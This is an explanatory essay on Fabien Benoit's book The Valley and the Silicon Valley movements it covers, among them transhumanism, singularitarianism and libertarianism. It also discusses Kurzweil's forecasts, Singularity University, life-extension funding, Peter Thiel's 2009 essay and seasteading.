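# Fabien Benoit's account of transhumanism and singularitarianism in "The Valley"

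## The book, its author and the ideas it examines

*The Valley, une histoire politique de la Silicon Valley* ("a political history of Silicon Valley") is a 2019 book by the French journalist and documentary director Fabien Benoit. It covers the part of northern California, south of San Francisco, where Apple, Google and Facebook grew alongside the venture capital firms that finance young technology companies.

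Transhumanism and singularitarianism both have followers in Silicon Valley. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, including ageing and death. Singularitarianism is the belief that machine intelligence will outgrow human intelligence and change will become too fast to foresee. Singularitarians call this point the Singularity and think people should work to bring it about or steer it. These beliefs become a subject for political history once very wealthy people act on them, because that affects how a society shares out power and resources.

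### Benoit and his book

The French national library's author page, BnF's *Fabien Benoît* (the library's preferred spelling), lists two books, *Facebook*, from 2013, and *The Valley*. It also links him to another director, Julien Malassigné, and to the economic and social conditions of Spain since 2008. Benoit had therefore written about one of the Valley's companies six years before he wrote about the region, and had looked at a European country after the financial crisis. Later, with Nicolas Celnik, he wrote *Techno-luttes*, on resistance to technology. That choice of subject is hard to reconcile with technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along its own path and that society can only adapt. But it is weak evidence about the earlier book, because a reporter can cover a movement without joining it.

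The subtitle of *The Valley* presents it as a political history, but the library's page has no summary, so Benoit's thesis is hard to document. Cellard and Heuguet (2024) mention the book in their introduction to *Au-delà de l’idéologie de la Silicon Valley*, an anthology of essays on the region's ideology. The blog Startup Book picked up the reference. Its author, who did not know Benoit's book, then disputes a sentence about Stanford University's patents on page 19 of the anthology, so the complaint does not apply to Benoit.

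Only the title, the year, the author's trade, the political framing, and the book's mention by other critics of Silicon Valley ideology are certain. Neither the library's page nor the blog's account of the anthology documents whether Benoit worked from interviews or archives, where he introduces transhumanism and the Singularity, or how he defines them. His wording on both remains unchecked, so any statement of what he argues about transhumanism would be guesswork.

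Benoit, like anyone writing a political history of Silicon Valley, had to choose between two accounts of where its ideas came from, or combine them. *La nouvelle bourgeoisie issue de la Silicon Valley* (Smyrnaios, 2021) follows the historian Fred Turner and starts with the Californian counterculture of the 1960s and 1970s. The central figure in this account is Stewart Brand, who moved between hippies, businessmen and computer people. According to Turner, the counterculture made it respectable to give up on politics and to expect social change from technology and enterprise. In passages quoted by Startup Book, Cellard and Heuguet object that the region's economic power and technical culture "far precede the hippie movement", and that government contracts and surplus capital probably deserve as much weight as utopian imagination.

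How a historian explains transhumanism depends on whether Silicon Valley began with the counterculture or with contracts and capital. A programme for remaking oneself with tools looks like a natural descendant of the counterculture if that came first. But if the contracts and capital came first, transhumanism looks more like something people took up once they were already rich, and the historian has to explain how they got rich before explaining why they believed in it.

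### Transhumanism

The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. Julian Huxley, an English evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, popularized it in 1957 in a short essay called "Transhumanism". Huxley thought that the whole human species could transcend itself, as only a few individuals had until then, and that this belief needed a name. He described the idea as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He thought this would happen mostly through knowledge and better social conditions, and the essay does not discuss thinking machines. Huxley was also a committed eugenicist who later presided over Britain's Eugenics Society, and his idea of improvement was closely tied to heredity.

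The present meaning of "transhumanism" dates from around 1990, when the philosopher Max More used the word for philosophies that seek to carry evolution past the current human form through science and technology. More's doctrine differs from Huxley's in allowing humans to become something other than human. More and his associates called their own version extropianism, from "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy. More appears in *Aventures chez les transhumanistes*, the French edition of the Irish journalist O'Connell's book about his travels through the movement. So does Zoltan Istvan, who ran for the American presidency as a transhumanist in 2016 and toured the country in a bus shaped like a coffin.

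*L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2020), a booklet from the French think tank Institut Diderot, traces the rise of transhumanism through the founding of its organisations. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, which became Humanity+ in 2008. Bostrom also directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that opened at Oxford in 2005 (and closed in 2024). In California, Peter Diamandis and Ray Kurzweil founded Singularity University in 2008.

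Singularity University belongs to Silicon Valley, but the World Transhumanist Association was founded by a Swede, Nick Bostrom, and a Briton, David Pearce, and the Future of Humanity Institute was in Oxford. French debate nevertheless tends to treat transhumanism as an import from Silicon Valley or South-East Asia, and to overlook the activists who set up associations and argued over what the word should mean. A history of the Valley can explain who gave these ideas money and an audience better than it can explain where they came from.

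Transhumanists also differ in their politics. In *La Silicon Valley a-t-elle peur du genre ?*, Apolline Taillandier asks whether Silicon Valley's rallying to the Trump administration was the logical outcome of ideas long present there, using transhumanism as a test case. Transhumanists dispute the boundaries of the body and the traditional family, which can lead them to a critique of gender, but the same wish to go beyond the natural order can also reproduce the dominant categories. She concludes that the movement is heterogeneous and that the new reactionary thought is also divided over nature.

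The definition is too broad, because it also covers taking a pill for high blood pressure, which nobody calls transhumanism. The usual solution is to separate treatment, which restores normal functioning, from enhancement, which improves on it. Ageing is hard to classify this way because it is normal and universal, but also the main risk factor for cancer, heart disease and dementia. A drug that slowed it would be both treatment and enhancement. Investment in life extension, meaning research aimed at slowing, stopping or reversing ageing, therefore does not by itself show that the investor is a transhumanist, since that depends on what the investor wants the research for.

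### The Singularity and singularitarianism

The idea of the Singularity came from mathematics and computing and had little to do with Huxley. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, recalled a conversation about how accelerating technical progress seemed to be approaching a "singularity" in human history, after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, for example by growing without bound.

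In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than humans could, and that machine could design one better still.

Good's conclusion needs a further assumption about speed. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many redesigns fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + …). In general, if the first takes a time *T* and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor, the total is *T*/(1 − *r*), which is finite only when *r* is below 1. If redesigns become harder at least as fast as the designers become cleverer, *r* is 1 or more, and the machines keep improving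 without completing infinitely many redesigns by any date. Much of the argument over the Singularity is about the value of *r*, explicitly or not. Nothing physical can go through infinitely many redesigns, so even believers have to expect improvement to slow eventually. Their main claim is that it will slow only somewhere far above human level.

In 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He used the word "singularity" to mark a limit on prediction, because he thought people cannot work out what beings much cleverer than themselves will do.

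These are all forecasts, and singularitarianism adds a commitment to act on them. In "The Singularitarian Principles" (2000), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a very young American writer on artificial intelligence, required singularitarians to believe that creating greater-than-human intelligence was desirable and to work for it. He later became one of the best-known opponents of building it. The broader definition given at the start also includes people who want above all to steer the singularity.

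A person can be a transhumanist without being a singularitarian. A biologist might, for example, work on drugs that she hopes will let people live to 150, yet regard talk of superintelligence as fantasy. She would be a transhumanist because she thinks people should live longer than anyone ever has, but a proof that machines would never outthink humans would not affect her research.

The second is a computer scientist who expects machines to become more intelligent than humans within his lifetime. He spends his career trying to make that development safe, and he would like to grow old and die in the usual way. He is a singularitarian in the broad sense because he works to influence how it happens. Yudkowsky's definition includes him only if he also wants it to happen. He is not a transhumanist. If he made the same forecast but did nothing to influence the outcome, neither label would fit him.

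Many people hold both transhumanist and singularitarian beliefs, for two reasons. First, the two movements share some routes to their goals. Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: single computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. The last two are already transhumanist projects. Second, a superintelligence might solve ageing, so people who badly want not to die have a motive to expect one soon. Kurzweil, who puts the Singularity in 2045, is the best-known example of someone who holds both beliefs.

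Critics often treat transhumanism and singularitarianism as parts of one thing. *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Torres and Sirius, 2023) discusses a "bundle" of seven ideologies, which the philosopher and historian Émile Torres assembled under an acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Even so, transhumanism and singularitarianism each have their own letter. Grouping the ideologies is useful for tracing who knew whom and who funded what, but less useful for judging whether the beliefs are true, because evidence against an early Singularity does not show that ageing is untreatable.

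### Libertarianism

Libertarianism is the political view that individual liberty and property come first and that the state should be minimal. French has two words that English translates as "libertarian": *libertaire*, for an anti-authoritarian left-wing outlook close to anarchism, and *libertarien*, for the free-market doctrine. Smyrnaios uses both, describing the hippies' spirit as *libertaire* and the economics that the Valley later absorbed as liberal or even *libertarienne*. Using "libertarian" for both would make it seem that little changed between the communes and the stock market.

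Libertarians disagree about how small the state should be. Robert Nozick, the doctrine's best-known academic defender, allowed a state that protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Murray Rothbard wanted no state at all. Neither position requires longer lives or more intelligent machines. *No Exit Opportunities* (Farrell, 2024) opens in October 2012, when the administrator of Silk Road, an online drug market, was running a book club for its users and assigning them Rothbard. Ross Ulbricht, who used the name "Dread Pirate Roberts", promised that people who left ordinary politics behind would find freedom in voluntary dealings with one another.

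Still, libertarianism and transhumanism overlap. Libertarians commonly hold that each person owns his or her own body. If so, the state has no right to forbid anyone to alter it, which gives transhumanists an argument for being allowed to try unapproved treatments. Early versions of More's extropian principles went further and included "spontaneous order", the economist Friedrich Hayek's phrase for the way markets coordinate people without a planner. A later revision replaced the phrase with "open society".

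The argument from self-ownership supports a right to enhance oneself, but it gives no reason to think that enhancement is good or to help people who cannot afford it. The sociologist James Hughes, who ran the World Transhumanist Association for some years, had the same hopes but drew the opposite political conclusion, and wanted governments to regulate enhancement technologies for safety and make them available to everyone. The investor Peter Thiel therefore combines two positions that others hold separately, libertarian politics and an interest in defeating death.

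It is unclear how many people in the industry are libertarians. Smyrnaios treats free-market economics as one layer of the region's ideology, on top of the counterculture, the engineers' faith in technical solutions, and inclusive values taken from social democracy. He also reports a survey of 691 founders and chief executives of American technology companies that had each raised more than a million dollars in venture capital. Of those who answered, 75.2% said they had voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 8.8% for Donald Trump, and 61.3% identified with the Democratic Party. Startup Book also expresses doubt that libertarians are numerous in technology, citing an analysis that found the region broadly progressive except on regulation.

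Libertarianism would show up in that exception, which a question about presidential votes does not measure. A founder can vote Democratic, favour higher taxes on the rich and still want regulators kept away from new products. On these figures, though, it would be wrong to call the founders as a group libertarian. Any claim that libertarian money supports transhumanism has to rest on particular investors and what they funded.

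## Ray Kurzweil, the Singularity and Singularity University

Singularity University is a training company in Silicon Valley, funded partly with money from the region. It is named after the singularity forecast by one of its founders, the inventor Ray Kurzweil. What Benoit says about Kurzweil or the company in *The Valley* is unconfirmed. In the same year as Benoit's book, Boët (2019) wrote a detailed French critique of the company, *La Singularity University*, as a master's thesis in communication studies. Boët analysed the company's website to work out how it turned the forecast into influence and income.

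### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil became known for building machines that read print aloud to blind people, and Google hired him in 2012. He set out his forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and defended it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The forecast starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that progress compounds because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. He accepts that any one technology runs into limits. Vacuum tubes could shrink only so far, for example, but transistors replaced them and computing kept getting cheaper.

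In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that imitating what a human brain does would take about 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) calculations a second, and he expected a computer costing $1,000 to manage that by about 2020. He predicted that brain scans would show programmers how the brain works, giving them the software to imitate it by the mid-2020s. By 2029, he expected a machine to pass the Turing test, meaning that judges who conversed with it in writing could not tell it from a person.

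After that, Kurzweil expects machines to improve their own designs and people to merge with them. Robots the size of blood cells would travel into the brain and link it to external computers. Benoit quotes his prediction that by the early 2030s there will be no clear distinction between human and machine. The Singularity would follow in 2045.

Kurzweil gave the dates 2029 and 2045 in his first book and kept both in the second. The size of the change he predicts is less clear. In 2005 he wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he expected people to have multiplied their intelligence "many millions fold" by 2045, and the 2024 book has a similar figure. These numbers are compatible because the first compares the machine intelligence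 created in one year with that of the whole human race, while the second refers to one person's enlarged mind. In both cases, though, Kurzweil measures intelligence by counting calculations.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Small differences in doubling time have a large effect on growth. Something that doubles every *d* years grows 2^(*n*/*d*)-fold in *n* years. Over 20 years, doubling every year gives 2²⁰, or about a million-fold growth, while doubling every two years gives 2¹⁰, or about a thousand-fold.

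Kurzweil's own figures imply a faster rate than either. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2020 and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. That ten-billion-fold rise in about 25 years takes 33 doublings, or one every nine months on average, though he thought the doubling time would keep shrinking. His factor of a billion comes from the same estimate. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on these $1,000 machines, it would get a billion of them, with a combined 10³⁵ calculations a second. That is a billion times the 10²⁶ he estimated for ten billion human brains.

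Actual prices fell much more slowly. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) covers 470 models of graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI work, from 2006 to 2021. Performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, 25 years gives ten doublings, or a thousand-fold gain, while Kurzweil's forecast required a ten-billion-fold gain. His milestone for 2020 was not reached either. A graphics card that Nvidia sold for $699 that year did about 3 × 10¹³ calculations a second at standard precision, so $1,000 bought less than a two-hundredth of his estimate for one brain, a gap that lower precision narrows but does not close.

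AI companies got far more computing anyway, mostly by spending more. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. Falling prices explain only a small part of this growth, which also depended on someone deciding each year to pay for bigger machines. The law of accelerating returns does not guarantee that they will keep doing so.

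### From more computing to more intelligence

The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, whose book *Le Mythe de la Singularité* (2017) Benoit draws on, objected that faster calculation is not the same as greater intelligence. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues later measured part of the relation between the two in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and researchers call its average prediction error the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss was proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power −0.05. A million times more computing, which takes about 20 annual doublings, roughly halves the loss, because (10⁶)^−0.05 is about 0.5.

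Halving the error can still matter enormously, because the remaining errors are often the hard ones. A model can guess many of the words in a mathematical proof from grammar and common phrasing, but it needs some grasp of the mathematics to get the rest right. The loss is therefore a poor measure of intelligence, and the amount of computing is a worse one. More computing has produced more capable machines, as Kurzweil expected, but capability does not grow in fixed proportion to computing, and "a million times more intelligent" has no clear meaning.

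Researchers also developed the software by training large networks, which resemble the brain only loosely, on huge quantities of text, rather than by copying it from brain scans as Kurzweil expected. If a machine passes his test by 2029, he will have been right about the date but largely for the wrong reasons, so his success would be weaker evidence for his 2045 prediction.

### Singularity University

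Kurzweil and his co-founder, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, began teaching on a NASA research campus in Mountain View. Dean, a reporter for *Popular Science*, thought a nine-week programme named after the Singularity sounded a little like a cult, but found the 40 people there "surprisingly sane". One member of the executive office had produced a film about life extension. *Merely Human?*, Vance's 2010 article in the *New York Times*, described a nine-day course that cost $15,000. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin attended through a remote-controlled robot that showed his face on a screen. Buzz Aldrin, who had walked on the moon, told the Mail & Guardian that being at the university made him think he had to do better.

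Brin's co-founder Larry Page spoke at the opening, and Google became the main sponsor. Boët also lists Genentech, Autodesk, Cisco, Nokia, the Kauffman Foundation and the investment firm ePlanet Capital as founding partners, with the accounting firm Deloitte one rank below. UP' Magazine reported that the French bank Crédit Agricole was offering a $35,000 scholarship to the summer programme, and that Google was paying for most of the university. The claim about Google is hard to confirm, since Boët gives no amounts and a main sponsor need not cover most of the costs.

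Philosophie magazine's *Sauvegardez votre vie (pour l’éternité) !* (2014) names Peter Thiel as another funder of the university. Boët's list does not include him, and the magazine may have confused the university with the Singularity Institute, a separate research organisation that Thiel did fund.

Singularity University gave up its non-profit status in 2012 and became a benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a social purpose. According to Boët, the old status had been frustrating because entrepreneurs learned what they needed there and then founded their companies elsewhere. After the change, the university could ask for shares in the start-ups it helped. It was never a university in the usual sense. It stated in small print on its home page that it did not grant degrees, and it has no accreditation, according to the *Singularity Group* article on Kris Yotam's wiki.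 The article also mentions allegations of sexual harassment, embezzlement and discrimination that became public in 2018 and went back to the company's founding.

Singularity University's pitch to executives was that leading brands were "in danger of becoming irrelevant", but that their managers could learn to think "exponentially" and get ahead of the change. Boët describes this with Ganascia's image of firefighters who start a fire so that they can look good putting it out.

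Boët's larger argument draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault's view that knowledge and power produce each other. Executives paid for knowledge that promised them status and useful contacts. The company gained income and prestige, and its teachers gained an audience for their books and talks. At the 2019 summit in San Francisco, a basic pass cost $2,495, and $9,999 bought a front-row seat and lunch with Diamandis. Organisers of the company's 142 local chapters in 66 countries paid nothing to use its name and could not profit from it. Boët thinks all this can make the forecast self-fulfilling, because people who believe in it change what they do.

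The thesis is good evidence of what the company offered, since Boët took the description from the company's own website. It is much weaker evidence that customers believed any of it. An executive could attend for the contacts without believing that the singularity would arrive in 2045. Established institutions were willing to work with the company, including the business school INSEAD, which agreed to develop executive courses with it.

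In late 2026 the company was still selling a very similar course. Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program* advertises five days at a Mountain View hotel for up to 120 people. The price has barely changed since 2010, but the course is much shorter.

| Executive course | Length | Price | Price per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9 days | $15,000 | $1,667 | Vance |
| 2019 | 6 days | $14,500 | $2,417 | Boët |
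| May 2027 | 5 days | $15,900 | $3,180 | Singularity University |

A full class in 2027 would bring in about $1.9 million before group discounts, compared with about $600,000 from the 40 or so people Vance saw. The sample timetable has one session, "Transcending Human Biology", on longer lives and on merging minds with machines. Most of the others cover subjects such as AI for managers, energy, finance and food, and a workshop on the last day helps participants plan what to do back at the office on Monday. The timetable fits an earlier account by the French blog Opinions Libres better than it fits a school for singularitarians. The blog described the university's "non-singular" projects and warned that talk of transhumanism and the Singularity could hide large industrial interests.

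The company has also changed how it delivers its courses. In Newsfile's *Singularity University* (2025), it announced a new online business and described it as a significant evolution, although it had been selling online courses for $495 in 2019. In June 2026 Singularity South Africa relaunched its executive programme as a 12-month course because, TechSmart (2026) reported, many organisations were experimenting with new technology but few were putting it to meaningful use. Boët's account of the business has held up well, because the company still sells preparation for disruption, and AI has increased the disruption it can offer to prepare customers for.

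### The forecast and the AI of 2026

Boët also treated the Singularity as a mythology that drew on science fiction. Scepticism about Kurzweil's dates was normal in 2019, even among people who worked on AI. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. Grace and colleagues' survey of a larger group in 2023 put the date at 2047.

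Some leading researchers now expect human-level AI sooner than Kurzweil does. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). His co-founder Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Both men work for a company that sells AI, so their forecasts warrant some caution, but they show that Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 has moved away from the fringe.

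Kurzweil also bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor in 2002 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each question the machine and three people for two hours apiece. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), found that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted only five minutes.

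AI has gone further in mathematics than in that contest. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found the proof with the company's model Claude. Anyone who dismissed machines of this ability as science fiction in 2019 was wrong.

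The later date depends on machines improving themselves, and there is now some evidence about that as well. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. (The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.) If that 26% took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). AI may also speed up the other 74%, so the actual gain could be larger. Still, an intelligence explosion requires each round of improvement to take less time than the last, and the rising share of work led by Claude does not show whether that is happening.

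Even very capable machines might change society slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. If they are right, life in 2045 could still be recognisable even if Kurzweil wins his bet.

Scepticism about the merger of people and machines has held up best. Surgeons have implanted electrodes in the brains of small numbers of paralysed people, some of whom can now move a cursor or produce speech by thinking. These devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury but do not make anyone more intelligent. No one yet has robots in their capillaries that link their thoughts to a data centre, and Kurzweil's deadline for erasing the line between human and machine is only a few years away.

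## Life extension and Peter Thiel's money

Kurzweil expects superintelligent machines to defeat ageing, but some people in Silicon Valley have funded attempts that need no such machines. These include repairing the damage that ageing does to the body, studying the biology of ageing to find drugs, and freezing the dead in the hope that someone will revive them. The investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel has funded work on repair and has signed up to be frozen. It is unconfirmed which of these projects Benoit discusses in *The Valley*, or what he thinks of them.

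### Repairing the damage of ageing

Aubrey de Grey, a British computer scientist who taught himself biology, compares the body to a vintage car, which can run for a century if its owner keeps fixing it. His programme, SENS (Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence), lists seven kinds of damage: lost cells, cells that fail to die when they should, cancer-causing mutations, mutations in mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy), waste inside cells, waste between cells, and stiffening of the tissue that holds cells together. De Grey proposed a repair for each, such as stem cells to replace lost ones. Doctors would not need to know exactly how the damage arises if they could remove it often enough.

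In 2004 de Grey said that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. If it instead stayed at one in a thousand a year, which is close to a young adult's risk, people would live for 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000, years on average, which matches de Grey's number.

The treatments could arrive gradually. A person with 20 years left uses up one each year, so if medicine adds more than one year annually, the person's remaining life expectancy grows. De Grey calls this "longevity escape velocity". In the longest-lived countries, life expectancy at birth rose by about a quarter of a year annually for much of the twentieth century. Medicine would have to improve more than four times as fast, and probably even faster for old people, because much of the earlier gain came from fewer children dying.

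Twenty-eight specialists in ageing replied in the journal *EMBO Reports* in 2005 that none of de Grey's proposed treatments had ever extended the life of any organism. That is no longer true. In 2016 researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported that clearing out senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but do not die, made mice live about a quarter longer. But the mice were genetically engineered to make this possible, and the idea has not yet worked well in people. Unity Biotechnology, backed by Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, tested a drug meant to clear out these cells in arthritic knees, but in 2020 the drug did no better than a placebo.

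De Grey answers that repairing one kind of damage should not be expected to do much, since the other kinds will still kill. The SENS Research Foundation dismissed him in 2021, saying that he had interfered with an investigation into allegations of sexual harassment against him. He then set up another foundation, which began testing his argument in 2023 by giving combinations of four treatments to 1,000 middle-aged mice. He hoped to add a year to their average lifespan, but the gains fell well short.

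SENS never had much money by the standards of drug development. De Grey gave it about $13 million of his inheritance. In 2006 Thiel pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which was then funding SENS research. He gave $500,000 at once and promised 50 cents for every dollar that other people donated, up to $3 million, so the foundation had to raise $6 million elsewhere to collect the full pledge.

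### Calico

Larry Page of Google launched Calico in 2013 to help people live longer. Its stated aim was to understand the biology that controls lifespan and use it to develop treatments. This was a more modest goal than the one on the cover of *Time* magazine, which had asked whether Google could solve death. In *Silicon Valley is selling an ancient dream of immortality*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) treats both Calico and Kurzweil's promises about mortality as versions of an old religious hope.

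Page told *Time* that curing cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy. The gain is small because someone cured of cancer at 75 still runs a high and rising risk of heart disease, stroke and dementia. Halving the risk of death from every cause would add roughly eight years, because that risk doubles about every eight years, so a person whose risk had halved would face the same risk as someone eight years younger. This is a good argument for studying ageing itself, whether or not one believes in immortality.

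Calico also had far more money than SENS. In 2014, Calico and the drug company AbbVie each agreed to contribute up to $750 million. Each committed up to $500 million more in 2018 and again in 2021. The total of up to $3.5 billion is a thousand times Thiel's pledge to the Methuselah Foundation.

The money has produced some good biology. For example, Calico's scientists studied records of more than 3,000 naked mole-rats and found that the animals' risk of dying did not rise with age as it does in other mammals. But Calico has not put a treatment for ageing on the market, and in January 2025 its drug for the nerve disease ALS failed in a trial. CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme*, a French critique, does not reject gene therapy or brain implants outright, but advises readers to separate announcements and promises from actual scientific advances. That seems the right way to treat Calico, which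 does serious work despite *Time*'s unserious question.

Public money funded one of the strongest results in the field. In 2009 a programme supported by the US National Institute on Aging reported that rapamycin, a drug given to transplant patients, lengthened the lives of mice even when treatment began at 20 months, late middle age for a mouse. Nobody has yet shown that rapamycin, or any other drug, slows human ageing as a whole.

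### Freezing the dead

Cryonics companies cool people after legal death and store them in liquid nitrogen at −196°C. The best known is Alcor, in Arizona. Max More, the philosopher who gave transhumanism its present meaning, ran it for most of the 2010s. Alcor has charged $220,000 to preserve a whole body and $80,000 for a head. Customers usually pay through life insurance, so cryonics depends much less on billionaires than Calico does.

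Ice is the first problem, because its crystals tear cells apart. Alcor therefore replaces much of the water in the body with chemicals that turn glassy when cold enough. These chemicals are toxic, and large organs can crack as they cool or warm unevenly. In 2023, a team at the University of Minnesota overcame these problems for a small organ. They stored rat kidneys in a glassy state for up to 100 days, warmed them evenly with magnetic nanoparticles, and transplanted them into rats. The transplanted kidneys kept the rats alive.

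That result matters for organ transplants, but reviving a person would also require preserving the brain connections that store memories. Doctors would then have to cure whatever killed the person and repair the damage caused by preservation. No one has cooled a whole mammal to storage temperature and revived it. Ball, in *The tech lords’ quest for eternal life*, sees some hope for slowing ageing but very little for reviving frozen heads, and the evidence supports that distinction.

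Thiel does not claim much for cryonics either. In Fortune's *Billionaire Peter Thiel says he’s signed up to be cryogenically preserved* (2023), he called the arrangement more an ideological statement than something he necessarily expected to work. The blog Balloon Juice quotes a profile in which he says that cryonics "is still not working that well" but is "better than the alternative". Ball thinks the industry's interest in immortality reveals a desperate fear of death. He may be right about some people, but someone who thought a small chance was worth paying for could also say what Thiel said.

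Critics have also connected Thiel with transfusions of young people's blood. The Week's review of Max Chafkin's biography of him says he "has been linked to" the practice. Thiel told an interviewer that he was looking into it, after experiments in which old mice surgically joined to young ones showed signs of rejuvenation. But the claim that he has had such transfusions is only a rumour. He has denied it, and in 2018 he told the *New York Times* that he was not a vampire.

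### The 2009 essay

Thiel stated his position most fully in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for Cato Unbound, the online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. Near the start, he explains that he still calls himself a libertarian because he opposes totalitarian collectives, confiscatory taxes, and "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual".

The third item does not obviously belong with the others, because governments levy taxes and build collectives but nobody imposes ageing. Thiel avoids this problem by opposing an ideology, the belief that everyone must die, which people can give up. But giving it up would not make anyone live longer without research, and taxes fund much of that research. The National Institute on Aging alone spends more than $4 billion a year, much of it on dementia. A libertarian could reply that private donors would spend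 the money better, but Thiel does not make that argument, and he does not mention death again.

Big Think interprets the line as pure individualism. On this reading, if my own existence is what matters most, I have no reason to accept my death for the sake of nature, God or country. This fits the wording, but the critic inferred the reasoning.

*One Weird Guy*, in the Dublin Review of Books, says that Thiel shares Silicon Valley's general aversion to paying taxes. ProPublica provides better evidence about Thiel himself. It reported in 2021 that he had put PayPal shares worth less than $2,000 into a tax-free retirement account in 1999, and that the account held about $5 billion twenty years later. He can withdraw the money tax-free from the age of 59½, which he reaches in April 2027.

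The best-known sentence in the essay is "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." Thiel had started a student newspaper at Stanford and thought it had changed little. He then came to believe that capitalism was unpopular with voters, and he took the bailouts of the 2008 financial crisis as proof. He writes that since 1920, the increase in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women have made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms, because libertarians find both groups hard to win over.

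This argument works only if freedom means mainly low taxes and little regulation. If it includes having a say in the laws one lives under, women became freer in 1920. The 1920s are also an odd choice for the last decade when one could be optimistic about American politics, because the federal government banned alcohol throughout them. After readers objected, Thiel added a note saying that it was absurd to suggest women would lose the vote, and that he did not want to disenfranchise anyone but had "little hope that voting will make things better". He did, however, regard women's votes as an obstacle to the society he wanted.

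Thiel's own proposal is to leave. He wants libertarians to find "an escape from politics in all its forms", and he considers three places to go:

- Cyberspace is already open. PayPal's founders hoped to create a currency beyond government control, and companies like Facebook let people form communities across borders. But Thiel admits that the escape may be "more imaginary than real".
- Outer space has no limits, but rockets had improved little since the 1960s. He did not expect the libertarian future of science fiction before the second half of this century.
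- The sea is less certain technically than the internet but much more realistic than space, and he thought settling it might soon be affordable.

Thiel also rejects technological determinism. He warns against thinking that technology has a will of its own and will guarantee a freer future, and describes a "deadly race between politics and technology" that one person's work might decide. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns includes no such race, and Thiel did not think technology was accelerating. Packer's New Yorker profile, *No Death, No Taxes*, begins with Thiel holding up an iPhone and saying that he did not consider it a breakthrough compared with the Apollo space programme.

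### Seasteading

Thiel wrote the essay to support Patri Friedman, a software engineer and grandson of the economist Milton Friedman. In 2008 Friedman had co-founded the Seasteading Institute, which promotes permanent settlements at sea. He argues that governments perform badly because it is hard for citizens to leave, since on land, moving to another country means giving up a house and a job. If homes and offices floated, their owners could tow them to a better-run settlement, and governments would have to compete for residents as companies do for customers.

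The theory overlooks some of the ties that keep people in place, since a family that tows its house away still leaves its friends, customers and school behind. The law is a more immediate obstacle. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has jurisdiction over artificial islands up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and being further out does not make an artificial island a country.

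The institute signed an agreement with French Polynesia in 2017, but the government dropped the project the next year after local opposition. In 2019 the Thai navy removed a floating cabin off Phuket where an American and his Thai partner had been living, and accused the couple of threatening Thailand's sovereignty. Thiel had cooled on the idea by 2017, when he said that seasteads were not quite feasible as engineering and were still very far off.

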